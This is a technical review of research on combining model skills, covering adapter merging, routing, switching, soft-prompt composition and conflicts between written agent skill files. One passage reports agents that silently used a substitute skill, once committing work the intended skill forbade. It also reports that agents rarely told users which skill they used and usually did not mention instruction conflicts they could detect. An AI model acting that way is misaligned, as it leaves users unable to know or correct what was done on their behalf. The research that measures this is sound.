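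Zhu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict interactions before a skill existed. They expected two new skills, summarisation and translation, to interact more with safety or instruction following than with maths. They compared each of the four pairs in the first group with each of the two in the second, and all eight comparisons came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt. Only four of the eight held on code prompts alone, and three on maths prompts alone. The pairs share adapters, which weakens this evidence. Their significance test had only 12 distinct ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect score gave p = 1/12, or 0.083. They wrote the predictions down in advance but didn't register them externally.

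### When a merge breaks the model

A high interaction ratio does not by itself show that a merge is bad. Zhu took merges that had badly damaged the model and removed the interaction from the model's activations while it ran. This recovered none of the lost performance, so the damage came from the individual updates at the strengths used in the merge.

Merging can badly damage a skill that both models had. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026), a maths specialist and a coding specialist built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model scored 84.4 and 81.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but a merge of the two scored 22.0. Seven of the study's 22 merges fell far below the base model, while the other fifteen stayed close to it or improved on it.

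To predict the outcome from the weights alone, Lee and colleagues used the score

c√(I/K)

K is the number of specialists, c is a constant that scales their averaged task vector, and I is the average variance between the task vectors. If two specialists change the same weight by 2 and −2, the changes cancel out, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. If only one specialist changes the weight, by 2, the mean is 1 and the variance is 1. Both cases count as interference, but the second may preserve useful knowledge that only one specialist has.

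With a threshold fixed in advance, the score correctly predicted the outcome of 12 of 14 new merges. Both errors were destructive merges that it had rated as safe, and one of them combined a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. Merges with low scores therefore still need testing.

The overall size of the task vectors separated good merges from bad ones about as well as their disagreement did, which fits Zhu's finding that the damage comes from the individual updates. In Lee and colleagues' data, more sign conflict went with better merges. These results don't fit the common explanation that merges fail because updates have opposite signs in the same weight, which the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as perhaps the most harmful form of interference.

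Lee and colleagues also propose a repair that averages the task vectors, then removes or shrinks the smaller changes. It raised the failed maths and coding merge's GSM8K score to 81.4, but the resulting update was only 2.2% as large as the plain average, so the model stayed close to its base. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the repaired model scored 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the maths specialist. The repair prevented a collapse, but the merged model didn't keep the full abilities of both specialists. The tests didn't cover safety, which merging can also weaken.

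### A frozen bank of adapters

Another option is to learn how to combine the adapters. According to *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), LoraHub uses a few examples of a task to estimate one fixed coefficient per adapter. Each coefficient strengthens or weakens a whole adapter, like λ in a merge. That paper's own method, READ, trains links between adapters instead.

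READ stacks the A and B matrices of all the adapters and places a small matrix G between them:

ΔW = B_stack G A_stack

With two skills, this expands to

ΔW = B₁G₁₁A₁ + B₁G₁₂A₂ + B₂G₂₁A₁ + B₂G₂₂A₂

Suppose the spreadsheet adapter is skill 1 and the audit adapter is added as skill 2. READ freezes everything that belongs to skill 1, sets G₁₂ to zero and trains only G₂₁ and G₂₂. The audit skill can then use the input features that A₁ picks out, which is the "reading" in the title, but it can't send its own features through B₁. With adapters of rank 8, each block of G has 64 numbers. Adding a sixth skill to the study's 3-billion-parameter Llama model required training only 21,504 numbers across all the adapted matrices.

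Before training the links, READ rewrites each adapter in a standard form. This is necessary because many pairs of matrices produce the same correction: for any invertible matrix R, (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA. The choice of pair makes no difference when an adapter runs alone, but it changes what G has to connect. Rewriting the same adapters in different ways shifted the scores by 2.8 points on average, and the standard form reduced this shift to 0.7 points.

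Li, Yang and colleagues tested 32 sequences of added skills on two small models. READ beat the best of 14 other methods on 24 of the sequences and led by an average of 0.073 on a scale where 1 is roughly a perfect score. All eight losses were on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Averaged over all the tests, READ scored 0.774 and LoraHub 0.504 with five examples per task.

The method protects old skills less fully than the paper's title suggests. The terms for the spreadsheet skill stay the same, but the new terms, B₂G₂₁A₁ and B₂G₂₂A₂, add to the layer's output on every input, including spreadsheet questions, so an old skill's answers can still change. The researchers also trained each addition on data from the old tasks, which may explain much of the method's success. When they varied the direction of the links and the form of the adapters, all six versions scored within 0.017 of one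 another. The tests covered only classification tasks and at most six skills, so they don't show how READ would handle an open-ended audit report.

### Choosing one adapter per request

Routing selects an adapter instead of adding several together. In *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026), the base model reads a description of each adapter and picks one, much as an agent picks a written skill. With 30 adapters, it made a suitable choice for 59 of 60 test questions (98.3%), compared with 31.7% for a simple keyword matcher. When several adapters covered the same subject, any of them counted as correct.

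The routed system kept most of the specialists' gains. On a test of writing SQL database queries, the base model scored 12.3%, the SQL adapter 41.7% and the routed system 39.7%. On most tests, the routed system scored within five points of the matching specialist. Some of the largest gains came from learning the required format. On a legal classification test, the base model scored 0%, partly because it wrote short labels where the scorer expected a number, while the specialist scored 84%.

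Routing can also reduce performance when no adapter fits the request. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the routed system scored 20.7 points below the base model, partly because the specialists' answers were in the wrong format. Most of the gap disappeared when the base model used the specialists over several steps but wrote the final answer itself.

Some routers choose an adapter for every token instead of once per request. Choosing once per request takes less compute and leaves a clear record of which adapter was used, but handling the March expenses requires two skills in a single request.

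### Switching during the task

*Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (Ge, 2026) tested switching adapters with two invented notations. Fauxjson is the data format JSON with its symbols exchanged, so that an opening brace might stand for a colon. Fauxthon is the programming language Python with its keywords and symbols exchanged in the same way. The model had to convert a data file into JSON or Fauxjson, then write a program in Python or Fauxthon to process the data. The model passed a task only if the converted file was correct and the program worked on all ten inputs.

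Ge trained one adapter on 20,000 Fauxjson conversations, another on 20,000 Fauxthon exercises and a third on both sets together. In the main condition, the model was given a 103-token example showing how to call a tool to load either of the first two adapters or return to the base weights. In another condition, a hand-written rule chose the adapter based on the extension of the file the model was writing. Each combination of notations had 50 tasks, for a total of 200.

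| Condition | JSON, Python | Fauxjson, Python | JSON, Fauxthon | Fauxjson, Fauxthon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model switches adapters | 45 | 37 | 30 | 4 | 116 |
| Hand-written rule | 45 | 18 | 30 | 8 | 101 |
| Base model | 42 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 64 |
| Sub-agents | 38 | 2 | 19 | 0 | 59 |
| Router that chooses per token | 41 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 43 |
| Fauxthon adapter only | 19 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 30 |
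| Fauxjson adapter only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One adapter trained on both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adapter trained on both notations had learned them well. When Ge asked for a single answer without the agent's tools, the adapter passed 44 of 50 Fauxjson conversions, compared with 23 for the Fauxjson specialist, and it also beat the Fauxthon specialist. But as an agent it failed every task, including the ordinary JSON and Python tasks, 42 of which the base model could do. From the records of its runs, it appears to have forgotten JSON and Python. Its Fauxthon programs had correct syntax but did the wrong thing.

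The model's lead over the hand-written rule came entirely from the tasks with Fauxjson and Python, where the model passed 37 and the rule passed 18. On these tasks, the model took a shortcut by writing the Python program with the Fauxjson adapter still loaded, which the rule didn't allow.

The shortcut also matters for the hardest tasks, which required both invented notations. The model passed four of these 50 tasks. If success on each skill were independent, its rates on the two single-skill columns would predict 37/50 × 30/50, or about 22 passes. But 37 is a poor guide because a Fauxthon program needs the other adapter. Using the rule's 18 instead lowers the prediction to about 11, still well above four. The rule passed eight, fairly close to that prediction. This suggests that switching can preserve both skills within one task, but that the model often switched badly. With only 50 tasks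 per cell, chance could explain the difference between four and eight.

The base model passed 22 of the agent tasks with Fauxthon, but none of the 500 Fauxthon program tests when it had to answer in one turn. It is unclear why, though it may have used the agent's tools to correct its programs. Either way, the 30 passes in that column don't measure the adapter's contribution alone.

Sub-agents did worse than switching and used far more tokens when they failed, with a median of 36,731 compared with 797. All these results come from one model, one training seed and one attempt per task. The tasks were synthetic, with only two adapters to choose from. The invented notations are also close to a worst case for forgetting because they give familiar symbols different meanings.

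In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a test on more realistic work. They trained separate adapters for planning, searching and writing on Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and used them to answer questions that required research. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Switching in a prescribed order | 45.47 |
| Switching by the model's own choice | 43.21 |
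| Full fine-tuning | 42.80 |
| One adapter for everything | 38.73 |
| Best merge of the three adapters | 35.66 |

Both forms of switching beat every merge on all eight benchmarks. Their advantage over full fine-tuning was smaller, and the 0.41-point gain when the model made its own choice is within the margin of error. A single adapter trained on everything did reasonably well here, so Ge's score of zero is not the usual result of training skills together. On average, the prescribed order also beat the model's own choice, whereas the model's own choice had the higher total in Ge. Neither study shows that models are generally better than a simple rule at deciding when to switch.

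### Cost, forgetting and replacement

A merged model is the fastest to run. After READ adds its correction to the base weights, response times are within about 1% of the base model's, whereas running the adapters separately adds 10 to 28%. A router must first choose an adapter, but switching to it took less than a millisecond in Adaptive Minds. Adapters also need little storage. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026), which turns written skills into adapters, reports about 24 MB for each, so 30 would take up 720 MB. The harness then no longer has to put those skills' full instructions in the context.

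Switching during a task also takes extra time. A model normally stores intermediate results for the text it has read, so that it doesn't have to reprocess it for each new token. These results depend on the weights, so after a switch, the system of Shi and colleagues recalculates them for the text it has kept. Switching and the associated processing took up 2.8% of the running time when the order was prescribed and 8.2% when the model chose. Training the three adapters took about twice as much computation as training one, but slightly less than full fine-tuning.

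Separate adapters have a clearer advantage when it comes to forgetting. Suppose two skills share weights, and gⱼ and gₖ are the gradients of their losses, the directions in which each error rises fastest. A small training step of size η for skill k changes the loss on skill j by approximately

−η gⱼ · gₖ

When two skills share weights and their gradients point in opposing directions, training one makes the other worse. Giving each skill its own adapter avoids this, because training one adapter doesn't change the other. Shi and colleagues trained a shared adapter on planning, searching and writing in every order. It lost 49.2% of what it had gained on writing, even with as many parameters as three separate adapters combined. Assigning the skills randomly to three adapters didn't prevent forgetting either, because each adapter still had to learn all three skills.

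Keeping adapters apart doesn't protect the base model's other abilities while an adapter is loaded. On HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, Ge's Fauxthon adapter scored 7.3% and the adapter trained on both notations scored 3.7%. The agents that could switch or delegate scored close to the base model because they could return to its original weights. How much is lost depends on the training. Shi and colleagues report that their adapters retained the general abilities that were tested.

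Replacing a skill is hardest after a merge. An engineer who has kept the old task vector can subtract it and add a new one, but must then retest the whole combination. In READ, later skills may use features an older adapter picks out, so replacing that adapter can affect all of them. With routing or switching, the engineer only replaces a file. Shi and colleagues retrained their writing adapter without touching the other two, and scores on two report-writing benchmarks rose by 2.40 and 1.21 points with the prescribed order. They caution that repeated replacements may still change which adapter the model selects, even if the others stay the same.

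## Why do trained skills that work alone fail together?

When an agent switches adapters, only one skill's weights act on the base model at a time. Soft prompts, which are short blocks of trained vectors, share one context, so if the office assistant's spreadsheet and audit skills were soft prompts, the model would process both together. Because the base model's weights never change, an engineer might expect two skills that work alone to also work in sequence.

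*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this expectation on small language models and found that it failed for almost every pair of skills. Six of the skills transform strings of digits and six edit short records. Each was trained as a soft prompt of 20 vectors. The tests supplied the right skills in the right order, so choosing the wrong skill could not explain a failure.

### One call or two

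The study keeps two measurements apart. Standalone proficiency, P_A, is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the right answer with only skill A's soft prompt in its context. If T_A(x) is the correct result of applying A to the input x, then

P_A = Pr[output with A = T_A(x)]

Composed accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model has both soft prompts and correctly applies A, then B:

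C_A→B = Pr[output with A and B = T_B(T_A(x))]

One skill moves the first digit of a string to the end, which turns 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. The model has to produce the final string directly, and a single wrong digit counts as a failure. If each skill were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, the pair would be right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025).

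The researchers compared one model call containing both soft prompts with two calls, in which the second skill works on the output of the first. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all usable ordered pairs and three training runs per skill.

| Task | Model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 |
| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 88.2 |
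| Digits | Gemma-3-1B | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Records | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 99.0 |

The 88.2% includes a training run in which one skill failed even by itself. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%. Accuracy in one call didn't improve with model size, but all the models were small by current standards and had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

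Two calls differ from one in several ways, so the comparison isn't matched. The first call writes out the intermediate string, which the second call reads as ordinary input. The extra call adds computation, and in batched tests the two calls took 1.61 to 2.06 times as long as one. The two soft prompts also never share a context. The result shows that the model can perform both steps, but it doesn't show which of these differences matters.

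The failures on records are more surprising because many of the edits don't depend on each other. Each record has a name, a city and a total. One skill writes the surname first, and another doubles the total. When two skills edited different fields, as these do, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 1.2% of single calls.

### An earlier success

Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) reported in *Skill Neologisms* that separately trained soft prompts can work together without joint training. They treated each soft prompt as a new word and inserted it where the skill's name would appear in the prompt, rather than always at the start. Ordinary words can already invoke skills in this way. Adding the word "XOR" to a few examples of that logical operation helped several models more than adding a description of it, though "XNOR", a much rarer word, didn't help.

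The base model, a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, could already perform seven digit operations, such as sorting and reversing. Every training example for a new skill used that skill, usually with one or two known operations. These examples left out one known operation, which was then combined with the new skill in testing. On these new combinations, a skill that replaces even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0 averaged 85%, and a skill that shifts digits to the right averaged 72%. When the training examples used each skill only by itself, the averages were 36% and 46%.

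A LoRA adapter had about 2.9 million trained parameters, compared with 17,920 for the soft prompt. It was nearly perfect on combinations from training but did worst with the left-out operation. Berthon and colleagues suggest that a small module has less room to memorise particular combinations. Soft prompts of more than 20 vectors also did worse on new combinations.

They then put the two new skills into the same prompt. The combination beat ordinary prompting with 10 to 100 examples of each skill at every string length they tried, but it was still far from reliable. *When Skills Fail to Compose* gives accuracies of about 57% for two digits and 21% for eight, read from the published plot.

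These figures also pool results from two orders of the operations. Shifting digits and replacing them with 0s and 1s gives the same answer in either order, but the prompt differs. With 472, shifting right first gives 247 and then 110, while replacing the digits first gives 101 and then 110. In the later study's rerun of the test, three new training runs had pooled accuracies of 49.4%, 27.4% and 48.0%. Their accuracies were 89.8%, 44.0% and 86.1% when the shift came second, but 13.6%, 13.6% and 12.5% when it came first.

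The published test had also used an unusually compatible pair of skills, replacing the digits and then shifting them. In the later study's main experiment, this was the most accurate of the 27 ordered pairs on all three Qwen models, and it reached 69.3% on the smallest. So the two papers mostly agree on the measurements. Separately trained skills sometimes compose, but success with one favourable pair is weak evidence about a whole library.

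Berthon and colleagues also tested ordinary language. They trained soft prompts on Llama-3.2-3B for two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, then asked for short texts that used both. GPT-5 graded the model on 50 test requests, and with the two soft prompts together, it did well on both skills. This experiment is closer to normal use than digit strings are, and the later study did not repeat it. But the text prompts also defined each skill and gave an example, so the soft prompts didn't have to supply all the information.

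Other work suggests that models have to learn to combine skills they already have. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do this. *SkillSmith* (2026), which generates new soft modules from stored ones, clearly beat the alternatives only after further training on the new task. Before that training, examples in the prompt were still highly competitive.

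### Familiar partners and replacements

Each digit skill in *When Skills Fail to Compose* usually worked when combined with the known operations from its training. Median accuracy was 100% in both orders on all four models, with exceptions mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 26 of 108 combinations fell below 90% when the known operation came first. A soft prompt can therefore work in the same context as another operation, at least sometimes.

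Unlike the new skills, the known operations were part of the base model, and each new skill had trained alongside them. To check whether the operation itself was the problem, the researchers trained a soft prompt to reverse digits, which Qwen2.5-1.5B could already do in response to a built-in command. The soft prompt scored 100% alone. When the built-in command followed another skill, that skill's effect was still visible in at least 96.9% of outputs. When the soft prompt performed the same reversal instead, the effect was visible in fewer than 20% of outputs in 16 of 18 cases.

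The researchers next retrained the digit skills alongside one another. In about half the two-operation training examples, they paired the skill being trained with another skill's finished soft prompt, which they kept frozen. Median composed accuracy rose to 98.0% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 95.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B with partners used in training, but it was 0% on both models with skills left out of training.

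Replacing each familiar soft prompt with an independently trained one for the same operation cut median composed accuracy from 98.0% to 12.7% on the smaller model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on the larger one. Every replacement scored at least 90% on its own. The old and new prompts started from the same initial vectors, and their training differed only in which examples the software sampled.

This makes it hard to swap one skill for another. A spreadsheet skill could pass all its own tests after retraining and still stop working with an audit skill that hadn't changed. The audit skill would have adapted to the old spreadsheet skill's particular vectors, so any replacement would have to match those vectors as well as the old skill's inputs and outputs.

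Testing each skill alone would miss this interference. A cutoff of 90% on the string length used in the main tests would have accepted 70 of the 72 digit skills, although every pair interfered on average. Testing skills in pairs could reveal the problem, but a library of 30 skills has 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, and even more sequences of three.

The replacement test covers only two related models and one training method, and the researchers added it after seeing earlier results. Familiarity also isn't always necessary. The soft prompt for reversing digits worked with the built-in command to add 1 to each digit, although its training never included that command.

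### What causes the failure?

The wrong answers do not clearly explain the failure. On digits, the model was more likely to apply only the second skill than only the first, but most outputs matched neither. On records, the earlier edit appeared more often than the later one, in 60.3% to 71.5% of outputs compared with 10.1% to 30.2%, depending on the model. The record skills were trained next to a filler that does nothing, so each may have learned to treat its neighbour as filler. That could explain why the later edit disappears, but not why the earlier one is often missing too.

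One possible cause is position, because a second soft prompt pushes the first one further from the digits it has to work on. Leaving 20 positions empty between the first prompt and the digits imitates this shift, and it made 63 of 66 trained skills fail, with their effect visible in fewer than 20% of outputs. But an ordinary prompt has no empty gap, so the test doesn't show how much of the original failure comes from position.

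To make the skills more robust, the researchers retrained them with random vectors or repeated neutral words inserted into half the training prompts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, all 18 retrained skills kept working when 20 random vectors followed them. But a second trained skill suppressed the first in 73 of 81 combinations of skill pair and training run, compared with 74 before retraining. Median accuracy with the two skills composed was 0.3%.

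To test whether the trained vectors do more damage simply because they are larger, the researchers replaced the second skill with random vectors of the same number and size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the first skill still worked with the random vectors but not with the trained ones in 25 of 27 pairs, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B in 23. The number and size of the vectors therefore can't fully explain the failure on these two models. On Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, only 9 and 12 pairs showed this difference, mostly because the random vectors were harmful too.

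The researchers also looked for a faulty step inside the network by copying activations from runs in which the first skill worked into runs in which it failed. On the three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cases, but the place where copying helped most varied from case to case. When they used the same place for every case in a model and a simpler measure based on the first digit of the answer, the effect exceeded every control in only 7 of 39 cases.

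Another test stopped the model from reading the second skill. The first skill did not recover in any of 22 cases, because its distance from the digits stayed the same. Blocking the second skill is equivalent to the empty gap, which already makes most skills fail. Restoring the outputs of selected attention heads, which gather information from earlier tokens, raised accuracy by less than 1 point in the cases where those heads were essential to the first skill.

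None of these explanations accounts for the failure in general. The cause could be spread across many parts of the network or lie somewhere the researchers didn't look. They also tried to use measurements of each skill alone to predict which pairs would interfere, but none of the eight tests on new models gave a significant result. For now, an engineer has to run two skills together to find out whether the pair works.

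### Repairing one pair at a time

Retraining one of the two soft prompts on examples that require both skills can repair a failed pair. In the digit example, an engineer would keep the shift fixed and adjust the swap until the pair turns 26647378 into 66747328. This training is based only on the pair's final answer, so the adjusted soft prompt may no longer be a good swap skill.

Retraining a skill to work in a pair usually made it worse when used alone. After retraining on eight examples, median accuracy on the pairs rose to between 4.0% and 52.3%, depending on the model, the training run and which skill the researchers edited. But the edited skill's median accuracy when used alone fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. More examples could fix the pair without fixing this problem. On record edits with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the retrained pairs reached at least 95.8% accuracy, while the edited skill's accuracy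 alone fell by 86 to 100 percentage points.

Rehearsal, which adds an example of the edited skill by itself for each combined example, prevents most of the damage. With rehearsal, the edited digit skills kept a median accuracy of 88.9% to 99.0% when used alone. Rehearsal also doubled the number of examples, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. When the total was fixed at eight, training on eight combined examples repaired a pair better than training on four combined and four rehearsal examples in 492 of 648 comparisons. The researchers didn't measure how well rehearsal preserves a skill when the total number of examples is the same.

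With more data, training can repair a pair without making either skill much worse on its own. With 64 combined examples plus rehearsal, at least 20 of the 27 pairs reached 90% on each of the three smaller models. At the largest data sizes, no skill in a repaired pair lost more than 5 points when tested alone.

Repairing a skill to work with some skills barely helped it work with others. The repair consisted of retraining a second skill with several first skills, using 256 combined examples for each pair. Average accuracy was 90.4% on the trained pairs but 10.4% with a first skill left out of the retraining, compared with 5.7% before any repair. Only 4 of the 27 tests improved by at least 10 points. These figures come from one set of skills on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so they don't establish how often repairs transfer in general.

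Another option is to leave both skills unchanged and train a connector, an extra soft prompt placed between them. Shared connectors averaged at most 10.6% on new pairs. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) had more success with a learned "and" token, which combined behaviours in ways the model had not seen in training. Those behaviours were properties of the output, but a digit skill often needs the previous skill's result.

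Repairing a pair of skills is worthwhile if people use the pair often enough. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, training with 64 combined examples and rehearsal took about two minutes. The repair saved that much time after roughly 283 requests processed one at a time, or about 11,000 in large batches. For rare combinations, two calls are simpler and need no new training.

### The same skills as text

Each record edit also existed as a written skill, with a procedure and two worked examples. When the edits affected different fields, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 91.7% accuracy in one call with the written skills and 1.2% with soft prompts. The written skills gave the model more information, so the format alone may not explain the difference. Adding the same worked examples to the soft prompts raised their accuracy to 27.5%.

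Combining soft prompts with text was sometimes worse than using text alone. Adding the matching soft prompts to a prompt that already contained the documents lowered accuracy by at least 10 points on 8 of the 18 pairs with different fields. Adding random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy that much on only one pair.

Written skills combined poorly when their order mattered. For example, adding 5 to a total of 23 and then doubling it gives 56, but doubling it first gives 51. On all six pairs of this kind, accuracy was lower when the documents were used in one call than in two, by an average of 62.7 points. Loading unused documents also lowered accuracy. With all six documents loaded instead of only the two needed, accuracy on the different-field pairs fell from about 90% to between 41% and 62%, depending on which worked examples the documents contained.

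## What happens when written skills conflict, and how can the conflict be settled?

Written skills combine better than soft prompts, but they can still conflict, because whoever writes one doesn't know what else a user will install. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two spreadsheet skills. One tells the agent to edit formulas and formatting with openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files. The other tells it to audit workbooks using only the standard library, which comes with Python. If the office assistant loads both skills for the March expenses, it has to work out whether it may use openpyxl.

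Huang and colleagues distinguish three ways instructions can interact badly. In a hard conflict, two instructions require incompatible actions in the same situation, so the agent has to break one of them. Two instructions are in soft conflict when they compete without contradicting each other, like a rule to keep code short and a rule to explain it in extensive comments. A redundant instruction repeats another, which lengthens the context without adding a requirement.

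The type of conflict depends on each instruction's scope, meaning the situations in which it applies. If the openpyxl rule covers only editing and the standard-library rule covers only auditing, the agent can follow both. If the standard-library rule is written as "use only the standard library", without "when auditing", the two rules are in hard conflict whenever the agent edits a cell.

Even a single author can write contradictory instructions. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes an automatic search for contradictions in the files that hold a project's standing instructions for coding agents. The search flagged 28 cases, and a manual check confirmed 16. One file told the agent to put new components in one directory, but its steps for creating a component named another. *Arbiter* (2026) divides the system prompt of the coding agent Claude Code into 56 blocks and lists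 13 overlaps, where the prompt stated the same rule in two or three places with subtle differences.

*SkillOps* (2026) counts two whole skills as redundant if they have equivalent preconditions and outputs, and a maintainer can then merge them. But two skills for writing commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to each code change, could meet that definition and still contain different house rules.

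### Two skills for the same job

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, studied how often users have two skills for the same job and what happens when they do. They reconstructed the skills that Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories and had a language model judge a sample of 3,754 pairs. They estimate that 23.5% of installed skills share a project with another skill that does the same job. The share was 37% in projects that had copied a whole collection of skills and 19% in the others. These are probably underestimates, because public repositories rarely include the skills that developers keep in their personal folders.

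The researchers then tested 312 pairs of skills with three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5, in 6,368 runs. Each pair consisted of an intended skill and a similar one that someone had added. They measured whether the agent completed the task and whether it met the intended skill's core functions, which are requirements that a capable model would usually not meet without the skill. In one pair, the intended skill saves a handoff note and forbids any change to the project's version history. When the similar skill was also installed, Haiku 4.5 used that one instead and committed the work. Haiku completed the task with and without the similar skill, so an ordinary benchmark would have passed both runs.

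Adding the similar skill lowered the share of runs that used the intended skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. Task completion didn't fall, but the share of core functions the agent fulfilled fell by 2.6 points overall and by 5.6 points among those that the similar skill didn't also require.

These losses are small partly because the agents often ignored the intended skill even when it was the only one installed. In that case, 30.3% of runs never used it, and the agents met 57.3% of its three main core functions. With only the similar skill installed, they still met 46.3%. Replacing the intended skill completely would therefore lower the score by about 11 points on average, and adding the similar skill lowered it by roughly a quarter of that. Some individual losses were large despite the small average, such as the broken ban on commits.

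Which skill file the agent opened first largely decided the outcome. In 79 combinations of skill pair and model, the agent opened different skills first in two runs that differed only in the order of the list and a one-character prefix on a name. Opening the similar skill first cut 9.4 percentage points from the share of the intended skill's exclusive core functions that the agent met. The loss was 22.1 points with Haiku 4.5 and zero with Opus 5, which often read both skills. In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the similar skill first, it did so before changing any files.

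Yan and colleagues intervened at this moment by adding a guard to the harness, which blocked the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill and told it to use the intended one. The agent switched in 96% of the 179 cases where it was blocked. Across all the guarded runs, the share of exclusive core functions that the agents met was 9.1 points higher than in the same tests without the guard. This is stronger evidence that the first read matters than the comparison of runs that happened to start differently, because the researchers decided which runs had the guard.

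The guard needs somebody to specify the intended skill for each pair. Products have different default rules for skills with the same name. Claude Code gives a developer's personal skill priority over the project's skill, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI do the reverse, and OpenAI's Codex lists both. A team that adds a skill to its project therefore can't be sure that every member's agent will use it. In Claude Code, the models still found and read the overridden project skill in 29.2% of runs.

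A user would rarely learn about the replacement from the agent's reply. In 113 runs, the agent used the similar skill instead of the intended one. It named the skill it had used in only one of these runs (0.9%) and never asked the user to choose.

Models often don't mention conflicts that they can recognize. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two instructions of equal rank that described incompatible personas. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of answers when asked whether both instructions could be satisfied, but in 22% when given an ordinary task. Another 36% of the answers to the ordinary task mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible. *ConInstruct* (2025) also found that models were good at detecting conflicts between instructions but usually didn't mention them. An agent that chooses between two skills from their descriptions has even less to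 report, because it may never read the conflicting instructions.

The main effects don't seem specific to Claude Code. In a smaller test on 193 of the pairs, with Codex and three OpenAI models, use of the intended skill fell by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 in Claude Code. However, the researchers raised Claude Code's limit on the length of the skill list. At the default limit, 95.8% of the lists shown to Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions, so in everyday use the choice of skill may depend more on the names alone.

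### When the model reads both files

A model that opens both files may not follow both. In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) put two skills for the same job directly into the system prompt and told the model to follow every rule of both. They wrote 16 pairs for jobs such as commit messages, bug reports and database queries. Each skill had six rules and one worked example, and a small program checked every rule.

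In each pair, one rule of the first skill is in hard conflict with a rule of the second, and another is redundant with one. A third is compatible with its counterpart only if the model arranges the output carefully, for example when both skills require their own last line. The remaining three rules of each skill conflict with nothing. For each test, the researchers named one skill as primary and counted its side of the hard conflict as correct. An ideal output therefore meets ten different requirements, six from the primary skill and four from the other.

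The tests covered seven models, from small open ones with about 4 billion parameters to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. Each model followed 93 to 99% of a skill's rules when the skill was alone in the prompt, but only 61 to 62% when the prompt also contained another skill for the same job. Adding an unrelated skill instead made no difference, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause.

The models often followed one skill and neglected the other instead of mixing rules from both. In 45 to 78% of outputs, depending on the model, they followed all three of the non-conflicting rules of one skill and none of the other's. For example, Qwen3-4B wrote a commit message that began with the ticket number and had every line that the second skill required, but it left out the first skill's lines for the reason and the risk, although there was room for both. A model that follows one skill completely and otherwise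 meets only the redundant rule satisfies seven of the twelve rules, or 58%, which is close to the observed average of 61%.

The worked examples caused most of this. On the six models tested, removing the examples from both files reduced complete takeovers from 45–78% of outputs to 7–41%. When only one skill kept its example, that skill accounted for 67–93% of the takeovers on every model except Phi-4-mini, which almost always followed the second skill in the prompt. The models seem to have copied the format of an example and missed the rules it didn't illustrate.

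The researchers compared several ways to get the missing rules back. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen model and GPT-4.1. "Rules met" is the share of the ten requirements that the outputs satisfied, and "perfect" is the share of outputs that satisfied all ten.

| What the model reads | Qwen3-4B: rules met (%) | Qwen3-4B: perfect (%) | GPT-4.1: rules met (%) | GPT-4.1: perfect (%) |
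|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the primary skill | 60.0 | 0 | 60.9 | 0 |
| Both skills | 58.1 | 0 | 58.9 | 1 |
| Both, with a line giving one priority | 62.1 | 0 | 62.6 | 0 |
| Both, with a line to apply every rule of both | 69.5 | 4 | 88.6 | 21 |
| Both, each ending with an example that follows both | 92.9 | 60 | 89.9 | 60 |
| One file merged by the same model | 79.3 | 10 | 94.7 | 57 |
| One file merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.4 | 87 | 99.4 | 94 |

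Adding a line that set priorities hardly helped, even though it specified that all other rules still applied. Telling the model to apply both skills worked better on GPT-4.1, but nearly four out of five outputs still broke at least one rule, often where satisfying two rules together took careful arrangement. With the files merged by Claude Opus 5.5, all seven models met 96 to 99% of the requirements.

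Much of the benefit came from the single worked example at the end of the merged file. Adding the same example to a plain list of both skills' rules raised GPT-4.1's share of perfect outputs from 30% to 89%. The example has to be correct to help. Opus 5.5 wrote examples that met all ten requirements in 30 of its 32 merged files. Mistral-7B never did, and its examples added nothing or made the results worse.

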